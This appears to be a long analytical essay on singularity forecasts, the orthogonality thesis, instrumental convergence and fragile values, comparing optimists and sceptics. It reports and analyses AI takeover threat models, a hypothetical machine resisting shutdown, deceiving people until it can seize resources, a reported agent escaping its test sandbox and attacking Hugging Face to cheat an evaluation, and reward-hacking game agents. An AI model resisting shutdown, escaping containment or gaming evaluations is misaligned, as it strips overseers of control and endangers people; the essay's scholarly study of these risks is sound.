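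Optimists say "soon" because they extrapolate from a trend, while pessimists say it because they doubt anyone can rule it out. Yudkowsky's essay on the three schools, which MIRI published in 2007, explains the difference. Kurzweil's smooth curves yield dates, but graphs of hardware prices don't show when AI will reach Yudkowsky's threshold of strong self-improvement. Vinge's school can date the singularity's arrival but can't predict what happens after it. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", a period that ended in 2023, and the end of the human era shortly afterwards.

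A pessimist who gives no date is also harder to refute. If there has been no singularity by the end of 2045, Kurzweil will have been wrong, while Yudkowsky and Soares could say that they never gave that date. Optimists can be vague about timing too. Max More, an optimistic philosopher who talked with Kurzweil in 2002, would say only that the singularity would come no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100.

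Kurzweil's 2029 date for AGI once seemed eccentric but is now fairly ordinary. The Free Press Journal (October 2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reported that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. According to Digg (November 2026), in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, his fellow DeepMind founder Shane Legg thinks a minimal version is more likely than not to arrive before 2028. These forecasts are about AGI, however, and Kurzweil expects the singularity sixteen years after AGI.

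Altman and Musk say that the singularity has already begun, but they can hardly mean what Kurzweil means. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, points out that Altman's version starts while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. Kurzweil's version involves an unmistakable break. Almost any new AI ability could count as a sign of Altman's version, so it is much easier to agree that his has begun.

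### The feedback loop

The classic argument for recursive self-improvement comes from a 1965 article by I. J. Good, which Awret, in *Introduction*, quotes. It goes like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

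Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The weak point in his argument is the step to an intelligence explosion. Each machine may be able to design a better one, but Good doesn't say how much better. If *k*, Yudkowsky's ratio of each improvement to the last, stays below 1, the first three statements in Good's argument all hold, but the improvements shrink and no explosion follows.

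Kurzweil has his own version of the loop, with equations. Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and let *W* be everything people know about building computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their power:

*V* = *aW* and d*W*/d*t* = *bV*

Together, these give d*W*/d*t* = *abW*, so knowledge grows exponentially and computing power grows with it. Kurzweil thinks the real trend is faster still. In 2002 he said the doubling time for computing power had shrunk from three years in the early 1900s to two by mid-century, and had since fallen to one.

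In these equations, progress stays on the same curve when machines become smarter than people, since computers have been helping to design computers all along. This may be why Kurzweil told Yudkowsky that very fast AIs would merely keep Moore's Law on course. Yudkowsky thinks the important change comes when machines take over the research, because progress then runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. He compares this change to a nuclear chain reaction going critical.

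Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both believe in recursive self-improvement, but Kurzweil expects progress to accelerate gradually, while Yudkowsky expects it to jump once AI crosses a threshold. Goertzel, an optimist, is closer to Yudkowsky on this, so optimism can't depend on how fast someone expects self-improvement to be.

AI is already helping to improve AI. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and complained that the company had overlooked how much AI could speed up AI research before automating it completely. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

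### Intelligence as power

Kurzweil told Science Friday that intelligence is "really the most important resource we have", and that somebody "not of right mind" who had a lot of it could be a problem, which is a version of the pessimists' worry. The historical argument for the premise is that people dominate the Earth because of their brains. Bostrom says we don't have especially strong muscles or sharp teeth, but our brains gave us complex societies and an accumulating stock of technology.

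In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky and Soares prefer an example from chess, in which you play Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. You would probably lose even if Carlsen started without a rook, so superior skill can make up for inferior resources. And if Carlsen made a move that looked like a blunder, you would wonder what you had missed. They call Alice "instrumentally efficient" relative to Bob in some domain if Bob can't predict any of the ways she falls short of her goals. Alice needn't be perfect. Carlsen is efficient relative to nearly everybody, but not relative to the chess program Stockfish. They think we should expect a superintelligence to be at least this far ahead of us in general, in which case it would already have noticed any flaw in its plans that we could find.

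They can also use the chess example to answer Vinge, whose claim that nobody can predict what superhuman minds will do seems to leave no grounds for optimism or pessimism. You can predict that Carlsen will win without predicting his moves, because you know from the rules of chess what he is trying to do. No comparable rules specify a superintelligence's goals, and optimists and pessimists disagree about what those goals will be.

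Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, disputes the premise that intelligence brings power. If intelligence means the ability to achieve your goals in many domains, he says, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, then the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, and physicists don't run the world. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died a pauper. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. He grants that intelligence matters a great deal for whole societies, since Britain built an empire partly because it had many people like Trevithick.

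One reader replied that a single AI could be a society, because thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue the same goals, and the right training could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. Patel's own forecast is fairly similar, since he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways". His forecast is a good objection to the idea that one machine working alone could outwit the whole world, but AI would still have enormous power if he is right.

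Both sides can find support in an incident from July 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes how an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from its test environment, got onto the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an evaluation. Nobody had given the agent authority or access, so it broke in through technical skill alone. But OpenAI was still able to shut the models down. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, said the models were only trying to complete a task that people had set, and had shown no ability to sustain themselves.

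Optimists and pessimists also have different ideas about who will hold the power. Kurzweil calls intelligence a resource that *we* have, while in the pessimists' example we are playing chess against Carlsen. According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), accounts of the singularity differ on whether the superintelligence will be a machine or an enhanced human.

### What outside critics attack

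Objections from critics who belong to neither group can help check which premises the two share. An objection that weakens both groups' arguments applies to a shared premise, while one that weakens only Kurzweil's probably applies to something specific to him.

Some of the best-known objections are of the latter kind. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the forecaster Theodore Modis argued that an S-shaped curve fits Kurzweil's historical data better than an exponential one, and that the growth of complexity should have peaked around 1990. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) quotes Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, who described a "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to learn anything further. Yudkowsky could accept both objections without weakening his own argument, because he neither extrapolates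 Kurzweil's curve nor expects strong AI to depend on advances in brain science.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes a more general objection. He disputes the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. Goertzel and a co-author once set the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. Such growth is often modelled as hyperbolic, meaning that it reaches infinity at a definite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad cites a famous hyperbolic model from 1960, which predicted that the human population, now a little over eight billion, would become infinite by 2026.

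He gives five reasons for doubt:

1. **The claim is extraordinary**, so it needs far better evidence than a claim about ordinary growth.
2. **Good ideas get harder to find.** In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep Moore's Law going rose eighteenfold.
3. **One slow step can hold up everything else.** If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the rest can't, the whole process becomes only ten times faster.
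4. **Physics sets limits.** The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat.
5. **More computing doesn't bring proportionally more intelligence.** Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasts and protein folding. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent.

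The last of these weakens Kurzweil's case most, since he reaches his 2045 date by treating a billionfold increase in computing as a comparable increase in intelligence. The slow step weakens Yudkowsky's case most, because an intelligence explosion has to be fast. The point about ideas weakens both their cases and Goertzel's.

Several of these objections have decent replies. Moore's Law held for decades despite the eighteenfold rise because the industry kept adding researchers. If AI can do the research, each improvement adds researchers too, and growth can accelerate as long as their effective number rises faster than the difficulty. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence mixed but says the returns to software research could plausibly be high enough for this. Thorstad answers that ideas run out because of the problem, not the researcher, as a pond runs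 out of easy fish whoever is fishing. But a better angler can reach deeper fish, and OpenAI's AI-written papers this year dealt with hundreds of open problems that human mathematicians had failed to solve. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, since a proof doesn't need a factory or a clinical trial.

The arithmetic about slow steps is correct, but even a tenfold limit on the speed-up would allow a decade of progress in a year. The evidence from chess is weaker than it looks, because chess ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds by about ten, so a straight line in ratings is an exponential in odds. Walsh warned believers that growth can look exponential on one scale and linear on another, and the warning applies equally to sceptics.

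Thorstad's most convincing point is that the believers had offered little support for their view. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionally more intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who wasn't very different from an average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. That is one data point from the easiest period in the field's history, and Chalmers confuses intelligence with a talent for designing machines.

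In Bostrom's more elaborate argument, the speed at which an AI's intelligence *I* grows equals the effort that goes into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If the AI supplies the effort, effort rises in proportion to *I*. With constant recalcitrance, growth is then exponential. To get faster, hyperbolic growth, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, which makes growth proportional to *I*². He illustrates this by supposing that AI's abilities double every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's Law and advances in software. But the effort behind Moore's Law was rising steeply, which suggests that recalcitrance was rising too.

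METR's estimate is better evidence than either of these arguments because it concerns AI that is helping to build AI. But it covers a short stretch of the curve, and Thorstad's complaint about Turing was that you can't infer the rest of the curve from one stretch.

Some defenders have retreated to a weaker claim. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) defend the strong hypothesis with a new growth model, but also argue that a weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to support. On Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad said the weak version drops both the accelerating growth and the leap to orders of magnitude beyond humans. He called it an entirely different claim, and said that until very recently everybody had agreed on the strong one. But in 2002 More was already defending a singularity he called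 a "surge", a rapid transformation of human life without any discontinuity. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position, rejecting the most extreme scenarios but finding it credible that self-improvement could bring dangerous changes in a short time.

Thorstad is right that pessimists who give up the intelligence explosion have to explain how one AI could pull far enough ahead to dominate the world, how it could kill everyone with more ordinary abilities, and why people should act now instead of leaving the problem to a better-informed generation. The evidence of 2026 helps them most with the last question, since AI expected within a few years isn't a problem for another generation.

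### Stakes and urgency

Thorstad's objections to the intelligence explosion, if they succeed, make optimists less hopeful as well as pessimists less afraid, and move both toward the forecast sceptics. He gives the example of people who consider having their brains frozen or scanned in the hope that a later technology will revive them. Both procedures are fatal to a living person. Someone who expects the singularity soon, and expects it to go well, might think this worth the risk, but it makes much less sense if the wait could be centuries.

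Accepting the shared premises makes the future matter more to both groups, but it doesn't settle whether that future will be good. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists much longer healthy lives and wealth that today's billionaires would envy among the possible results, but also a takeover by AI or by whichever people control it.

People who agree that powerful AI is coming soon can still disagree about whether delaying it would save lives. Kurzweil thinks medical progress now gives back about four months of life expectancy for every year that passes, and will give back a full year sometime between 2029 and 2035. When somebody asked whether anyone at a 2024 talk would live for five hundred years, he replied "Absolutely", provided they were still alive in five (*Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025). If he is right, more people die just short of that point with every year of delay. But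 if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that AI would kill everyone, delay keeps humanity alive for longer.

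## Whether intelligence brings good goals

A superintelligence able to cure every disease would also be able to kill everybody, so the outcome would depend on its goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that nobody should count on those goals being sensible, although many people feel that a mind so far above ours would have sensible ones. One of his examples is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi, which never end. No company is likely to build this machine on purpose, but it is a good test case for each step of the pessimists' argument and each of the optimists' replies.

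### Three versions of the orthogonality thesis

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. He allows a few exceptions. A very stupid system couldn't hold a very complicated goal in memory, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

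Much of the support for the thesis comes from Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A planner can apply this skill to any end. The pi machine would use it to find faster algorithms, just as a medical AI would use it to find drugs. Bostrom doesn't claim that the pi machine would be wise, or even fully rational. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pain in the ordinary way, except that he never minds pain that will come on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be a superb planner, and planning is what matters when we ask what a powerful machine would do.

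The thesis also draws support from the 18th-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, the pi machine could learn everything about ethics and keep calculating, unless it already wanted to be good. Bostrom thinks his thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. A strong enough desire for digits might outweigh any motivation that moral beliefs provide, or a mind might become extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that would motivate it.

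All of this concerns what is possible. But people also use "orthogonality" for stronger claims, and it helps to separate three of them:

1. A superintelligence with bad or pointless final goals is possible.
2. It would be as easy to build as one with good goals.
3. Current methods will probably produce one.

Bostrom's thesis is only the claim about possibility, and he says in a footnote that it doesn't make any particular goal easy to install. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* goes somewhat further, arguing that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against a common confusion, which is to think that because few pairings of intelligence and goals are impossible, all are about equally likely.

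Pessimists need to claim that current methods will probably give a superintelligence the wrong goals, or something close to this. Yudkowsky and Soares can't forecast that superintelligence will kill everyone just because it could have bad goals. A brilliant surgeon could in principle care only about counting grains of sand, but hospitals don't screen surgeons for this because it is so unlikely. The claim that bad goals are possible refutes only those who think every superintelligence is bound to be good, as Yudkowsky did in the 1990s. Other optimists can accept it without changing their view.

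Bostrom suspects that the pi machine would be technically easier to build than a superintelligence that values human welfare. This matters because builders are often in a hurry. If he is right, a careless company might build something like the pi machine by accident, though a careful one might still avoid it.

### Goertzel's interdependency thesis

In 2012, Muehlhauser asked Goertzel about Bostrom's paper. Goertzel said that the orthogonality thesis might be true, "but who cares about possibility 'in principle'?" He instead proposed an interdependency thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are "highly and subtly interdependent" in the actual world, so minds at a given level of intelligence will have some goals far more often than others.

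He doubted that anyone would ever see a superintelligence built to calculate pi, because the calculation is fairly simple and may not need one. If somebody built the machine anyway and connected it to the real world, he expected its goal to change to something "less idiotic". Muehlhauser couldn't see why it would. A mind that wants digits of pi has a reason to protect that goal, because changing it would mean fewer digits. A commenter under the debate added that plenty of humans happily spend their lives on pi, looking for patterns in it, proving theorems about it and building supercomputers to calculate it.

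Muehlhauser's reply works for a machine that is already intelligent and has a settled goal, but less well for one that is still learning. The experiences that increase a learning machine's abilities may also change its goals, and it may not yet be clever enough to protect them. This seems the most plausible reading of Goertzel's thesis. Read this way, the thesis is about how minds develop, not which minds could exist, so Hume's point about belief and desire doesn't count against it.

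In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung discusses a similar idea from the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. Railton bases this partly on evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, it would be hard to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve problems. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a related argument from biology that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so values shape its intelligence from the start. The paper therefore dismisses stories about single-minded machines as highly unrealistic.

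Intelligence could come with the wrong goals. As Goertzel worded it, the interdependency thesis would be true even if nearly all superintelligences were ruthless. The biological argument has the same problem, since a superintelligence that valued its own survival above everything is one of the things pessimists fear. Goertzel must also show that the goals that come with high intelligence are good for us, and he admitted to Shapira that he hadn't managed to do this for an AGI that starts out nasty.

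Dung sees some evidence that intelligence and goals are independent in how AI developers work now. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a score that someone else specifies, and developers can make it excel at maximising nearly any score, even a silly one. Some systems meant to play video games have found tricks that earn points without playing the game properly, such as moving in circles forever.

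Dung leaves open whether training on just any score could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. The pi machine suggests a reason for doubt. A system that earned points only for digits of pi would get good at calculating pi, but it's hard to see how it would learn chemistry or politics. Builders who want a general intelligence have to train it on a wide range of tasks, many involving people. They are therefore unlikely to build a pure pi machine, but this doesn't show that the system they do build would be kind.

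Goertzel's other reply, which he once gave to Salamon, is that builders don't choose at random from all possible minds. Bostrom doesn't assume that they do. He says that if designers can engineer an AI's goals, we can predict that it will pursue the goals they chose, and that an AI copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives. But Goertzel's reply depends on builders being able to give an AI the goals they intend.

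### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argued that the case for danger contains a logical mistake. They reduced it to three lines:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

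They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, which is the human kind but more of it. Orthogonality holds only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a goal without questioning it. They see no reason why a mind with more general intelligence than ours couldn't question its goals and sometimes change them, as humans can.

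Their example is a massively improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays Go. Pessimists expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. If the program never thinks about anything beyond the board, it is no threat to us. If it can think about bribes, bank robberies and its own power supply, Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to say that its thinking stops just before it reaches ethics. (They still consider the risk worth investigating, and they think that badly designed instrumental AI could do very significant damage.)

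Häggström (2021), a mathematician and a pessimist, replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that a superintelligence would be perfectly able to reflect on its goals. But he argues that it would need a standard to decide whether another goal was better, and its only standard at that moment would be the goal it already had. If the pi machine considered preserving ecosystems instead, it would judge both goals by how many digits of pi they would lead to, and keep its current one. It might switch in unusual situations, for example if a stronger AI threatened to smash it unless it changed its goal, and promised a huge number of digits if it did.

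Häggström also points out that greater intelligence makes some false conclusions harder to reach, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" just means "bad for calculating pi", then killing everyone isn't bad if it doesn't change how many digits are calculated, and a superintelligent machine built to calculate pi would be too intelligent to believe that it is.

This answers the charge that the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, because skill at reaching goals is enough for both if it covers every subject, including ethics. But Häggström describes an agent that knows exactly what its final goal is and judges everything by it. People have many goals, don't know precisely what they are, and revise some in light of others. Häggström attributes this to human confusion. AIs that learn from humans might be confused in the same way, and only evidence about trained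 models can settle whether they are.

Häggström also admits that one of his replies is a little circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a machine devoted to making paperclips couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström said that a machine that did would never really have had paperclips as its final goal. This assumes that such stable final goals are possible, which was part of what they were arguing about.

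### Whether a wise mind would see what is right

Häggström's reply would fail if there were a standard of right and wrong that didn't depend on the machine's goals, and if understanding that standard were enough to make the machine follow it. As Müller and Cannon explain, Immanuel Kant thought that more rational beings have both better moral insight and better motivation to act on it, while Hume denied this. If Hume was right, the pi machine could grow more intelligent forever without its goal improving. An intelligence explosion might improve an AI's morals on Kant's view, but only if intelligence came with rationality in Kant's sense, and a machine could perhaps be a brilliant planner without it.

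Häggström calls this hope the Moral Realism Tall Order, because it requires three things to be true at once:

1. There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them (moral internalism).

He is sceptical but doesn't rule it out. He thinks the possibility that all three are true lowers the probability of catastrophe, but not to zero.

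Professional opinion doesn't offer much reassurance either. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of the philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned toward realism, and about 41% toward internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

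Dung also argues that internalism wouldn't protect us even if it were true. Strong internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge an action to be wrong without feeling some motivation to avoid it. They accept that some people, perhaps including psychopaths, can discuss ethics expertly without caring about it, but they say these people aren't making sincere moral judgements. If the pi machine told us that killing is wrong and then killed us all to build computers from our bodies, an internalist would conclude only that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong. A Kantian could insist that fully understanding morality changes what a mind wants, but the pi machine can predict and plan without that kind of understanding, which is enough to make it dangerous.

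Even an AI that discovered the true morality and obeyed it might not be good for humanity. Häggström recalls Bostrom's point, from his 2014 book, that if only pleasure mattered, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to rearrange all available matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way. An AI that followed moral truth would also be harder to steer, because it might reject the values its makers gave it. So optimists who rely on moral realism have to hope that the moral truth favours preserving humanity.

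The mathematician Stuart Armstrong suggested an intermediate position to Häggström, in which an AI that revises its goals might drift until it reaches one of a limited number of stable points. If orthogonality holds, nearly every goal is stable, and if the Tall Order holds, only the morally correct one is. If there are several stable points, builders would have to start the AI close enough to a good one. Goertzel's view that a compassionate AGI would stay compassionate is consistent with this position.

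### How a pointless goal becomes dangerous

Orthogonality alone doesn't imply danger. If a superintelligence could have almost any goal, it could be devoted to human happiness, and the pi machine might sit harmlessly in a basement. To explain why it wouldn't stay there, pessimists add instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give an agent reasons for the same intermediate ones. Bostrom's argument applies to the pi machine as follows:

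1. The machine can't calculate digits after somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to survive, even if it doesn't value its own existence.
2. It would stop calculating if somebody gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to protect the one it has.
3. It could find faster methods if it were more intelligent, so it has a reason to improve itself.
4. Better chips would give it more digits per second, so it has a reason to develop technology.
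5. There is always another digit, so it has a use for all the matter and energy it can get. Space probes that copy themselves would make even distant resources cheap.
6. People might try to turn it off, and they occupy a planet full of useful matter. It therefore has a reason to get rid of them if it can.

The machine might behave well for a long time, because while it depended on people, cooperating with them might be the best way to get more digits. If it ever expected to get more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

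Giving the machine a smaller task, such as finding only the first hundred digits, may not help. If it had no other goal, it could keep building computers to check its answer, since every check would make it slightly more certain. Bostrom makes this point about a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. But he allows that an agent may have much weaker reasons to gather resources if it lacks the technology to do so easily, or if it has rivals as powerful as itself.

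### From useful to catastrophic

Goertzel accepted that things like survival and resources would help with a "wide range" of goals in a wide range of situations, but denied that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue them. A wide range could still leave out the AIs that people will actually build. To him, the inference seemed to assume that something like natural selection would produce these agents, when careful engineers might do so instead. If Bostrom had said "nearly all feasible" goals, Goertzel would have found the inference more acceptable but would have rejected the premise.

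Muehlhauser answered that intelligent systems make plans to achieve their goals, so they will see that survival and resources are useful. He argued that if engineers added rules against pursuing either, a superhuman AI would see that it could do better by getting around the rules. Goertzel doubted that we could usefully describe such a mind as optimising anything. He compared doing so to a dog thinking of a human as an "eating and mating power".

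Muehlhauser's answer is convincing for the pi machine, which has only one goal. It is less convincing for an agent with several. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
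- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would rather earn a salary than rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people try to take over the world, and most wouldn't like the idea. So pessimists have to show that an AI's other values wouldn't hold it back. The pi machine example doesn't show this, because that machine has no other values.

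Suppose a machine built to calculate digits of pi also valued each human life as much as a trillion digits. Eight billion people would then be worth 8 × 10²¹ digits, and a machine that could turn planets into computers might calculate far more than that. Thorstad calls this kind of failure "rapid swamping", because enough of one good outweighs everything else. An AI could avoid it by valuing each extra digit less than the last, or by refusing to trade lives for digits at all. Thorstad grants that AIs will probably have slightly wrong goals, but asks for an argument that their goals will be wrong enough to cause this failure.

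He also examines a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their example, an AI can enter one of two rooms or shut down. Each room lets it move between several states, while shutdown leaves it in one state forever. For any set of rewards for these states, most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour entering a room. Turner and colleagues concluded that AIs will tend to avoid shutdown, and conjectured that they will tend to gather resources at others' expense.

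Thorstad's reply to this is a more careful version of Goertzel's point about random minds. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a man who prefers robbery. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, most ways of shuffling the numbers favour some crime. It doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become a criminal, because his upbringing didn't shuffle his values. Training doesn't shuffle an AI's values either, so the same argument doesn't show that an AI could easily end up with bad goals.

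In his other example, Dreamland, designers replace the shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states where the AI counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same method of counting, most sets of rewards would now favour Dreamland over the rooms. If this prediction is good, designers have an easy way to make AIs safe. If it isn't, because a sophisticated AI would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then counting states doesn't tell us much about shutdown either.

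### How much of instrumental convergence survives

The best reply is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which answers an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney defends only the idea that power is useful whatever you want, not the whole case for catastrophe. He imagines an agent whose goals we know almost nothing about. It prefers some outcomes to others, but no outcome is more likely than any other to be its favourite. It always chooses whatever gives it the best expected result.

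He measures power by the range of probabilities the agent can bring about. If one situation offers everything another does and something more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first extends the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is virtually certain to choose it. Survival fits this pattern well because a living agent can usually get whatever would have happened after its death by doing nothing, and it can also do other things.

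In many real choices, though, each option offers something that the other lacks. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what his unknown agent will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two kinds of power on offer:

| | Power to rule out any one outcome, leaving the others equally likely | Power to give any one outcome a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others |
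|---|---|---|
| Agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally | Certain to avoid what it hates | 5/6 chance of avoiding it |
| Agent that wants one outcome and nothing else | 1/3 chance of getting it | 1/2 chance of getting it |

An agent that hates one outcome would choose the power to rule it out, while an agent that wants only one outcome would choose the power to promote it. If we don't know which kind of agent we have, we can't predict its choice by asking which option gives it more power.

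The difficulty mostly disappears when an agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No such agent would prefer another situation, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is most informative about AIs with a good chance of dominating the world. It may be fairly uninformative about AIs that face many rivals, because trying to seize power is then risky. He adds that even a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough reason to worry.

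Tarsney does not answer Thorstad's main objection. He acknowledges that he has given no reason to think the goals of real AIs will be anything like random, and that they might predictably have values that make them uninterested in seizing power. But his result is more awkward for optimists than for Thorstad, who is sceptical of the forecasts and can doubt that any AI will come close to absolute power. Kurzweil and Goertzel expect machines that could have such power, so their optimism depends on the machines caring enough about us not to take it, or using it well if they do.

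## Whether values that are slightly wrong lead to disaster

Developers train AI on human writing and judgements, so a superintelligence might well end up with values close to ours. Nobody expects a company to build one that cares only about pi. The orthogonality thesis doesn't establish whether values close to ours would be close enough to avoid catastrophe. Thorstad asks why slightly wrong goals should lead to catastrophe, and the pessimists' main answer is that human values are fragile.

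### Complexity and fragility

The best-known statement of the claim comes from Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*. He argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human morality reliably and in detail. This combines two ideas:

1. Human values are complex. They have many parts, and nobody can write them all down.
2. Human values are fragile. Getting a small part wrong is ruinous.

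Complexity and fragility don't imply each other. A wedding cake recipe with two hundred steps is complex but not fragile, because most mistakes still leave a cake that the guests will eat, while a bicycle lock's four-digit combination is simple but fragile, because one wrong digit keeps the lock shut. Muehlhauser didn't separate the two ideas when he told Goertzel that what humans want is "complex and fragile", and added that we are still confused about what it is. Our confusion is a good reason to think that human values are complex, but it doesn't show that they are fragile.

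Yudkowsky supports fragility with three thought experiments. Each removes one value from a mind that has nearly all the others:

1. Without boredom, the mind finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.
2. Without any concern for reality, it feels as though it has made discoveries, found love and helped its friends, but it has done none of these things.
3. Without any concern for conscious experience, it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. (Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this one was possible.)

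Boredom is the most interesting case because it seems so minor. Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored, because trying new things is useful only up to a point. Someone who wanted only the best dinner in town would try a few dozen restaurants, then order the same dish at the best one every night. People want novelty for its own sake, which he thinks is a quirk of our evolution.

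He would welcome a future very unlike the present, even a galactic civilization of strange beings whose lives he couldn't understand. But he thinks the wish for a strange and varied future is a human value, and that a machine without it would have no reason to create such a future.

The thought experiments support a weaker claim than the slogan makes. Yudkowsky himself says that only some omissions would be fatal. In his essay *In Praise of Boredom*, from the same month, he picked sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and said we might even want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these few. He called making such a list a fool's errand, but if the list is even roughly right, AI builders must get a few values right and could make mistakes in many others without disaster.

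In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports another objection, made by the AI researcher Katja Grace, that these examples are very particular ways of being slightly different. Each deletes a value completely, whereas a trained machine might have all our values in a slightly distorted form. Yudkowsky has also claimed that if you began randomly changing an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly. The boredom example doesn't establish this, and he didn't argue for it at length in 2009, when he said that the full defence took up about three-quarters of his blog.

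### A theorem about leaving things out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned part of the claim into mathematics. Their model makes four assumptions:

1. People care about several attributes of the world, and always prefer more of each.
2. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.
3. People give a robot a goal that mentions only some of the attributes.
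4. The robot pushes this goal as high as it can, and nobody ever changes it.

They prove that if the robot settles on a final state of the world, every attribute missing from its goal ends up at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute its goal does include, so it would not yet have settled.

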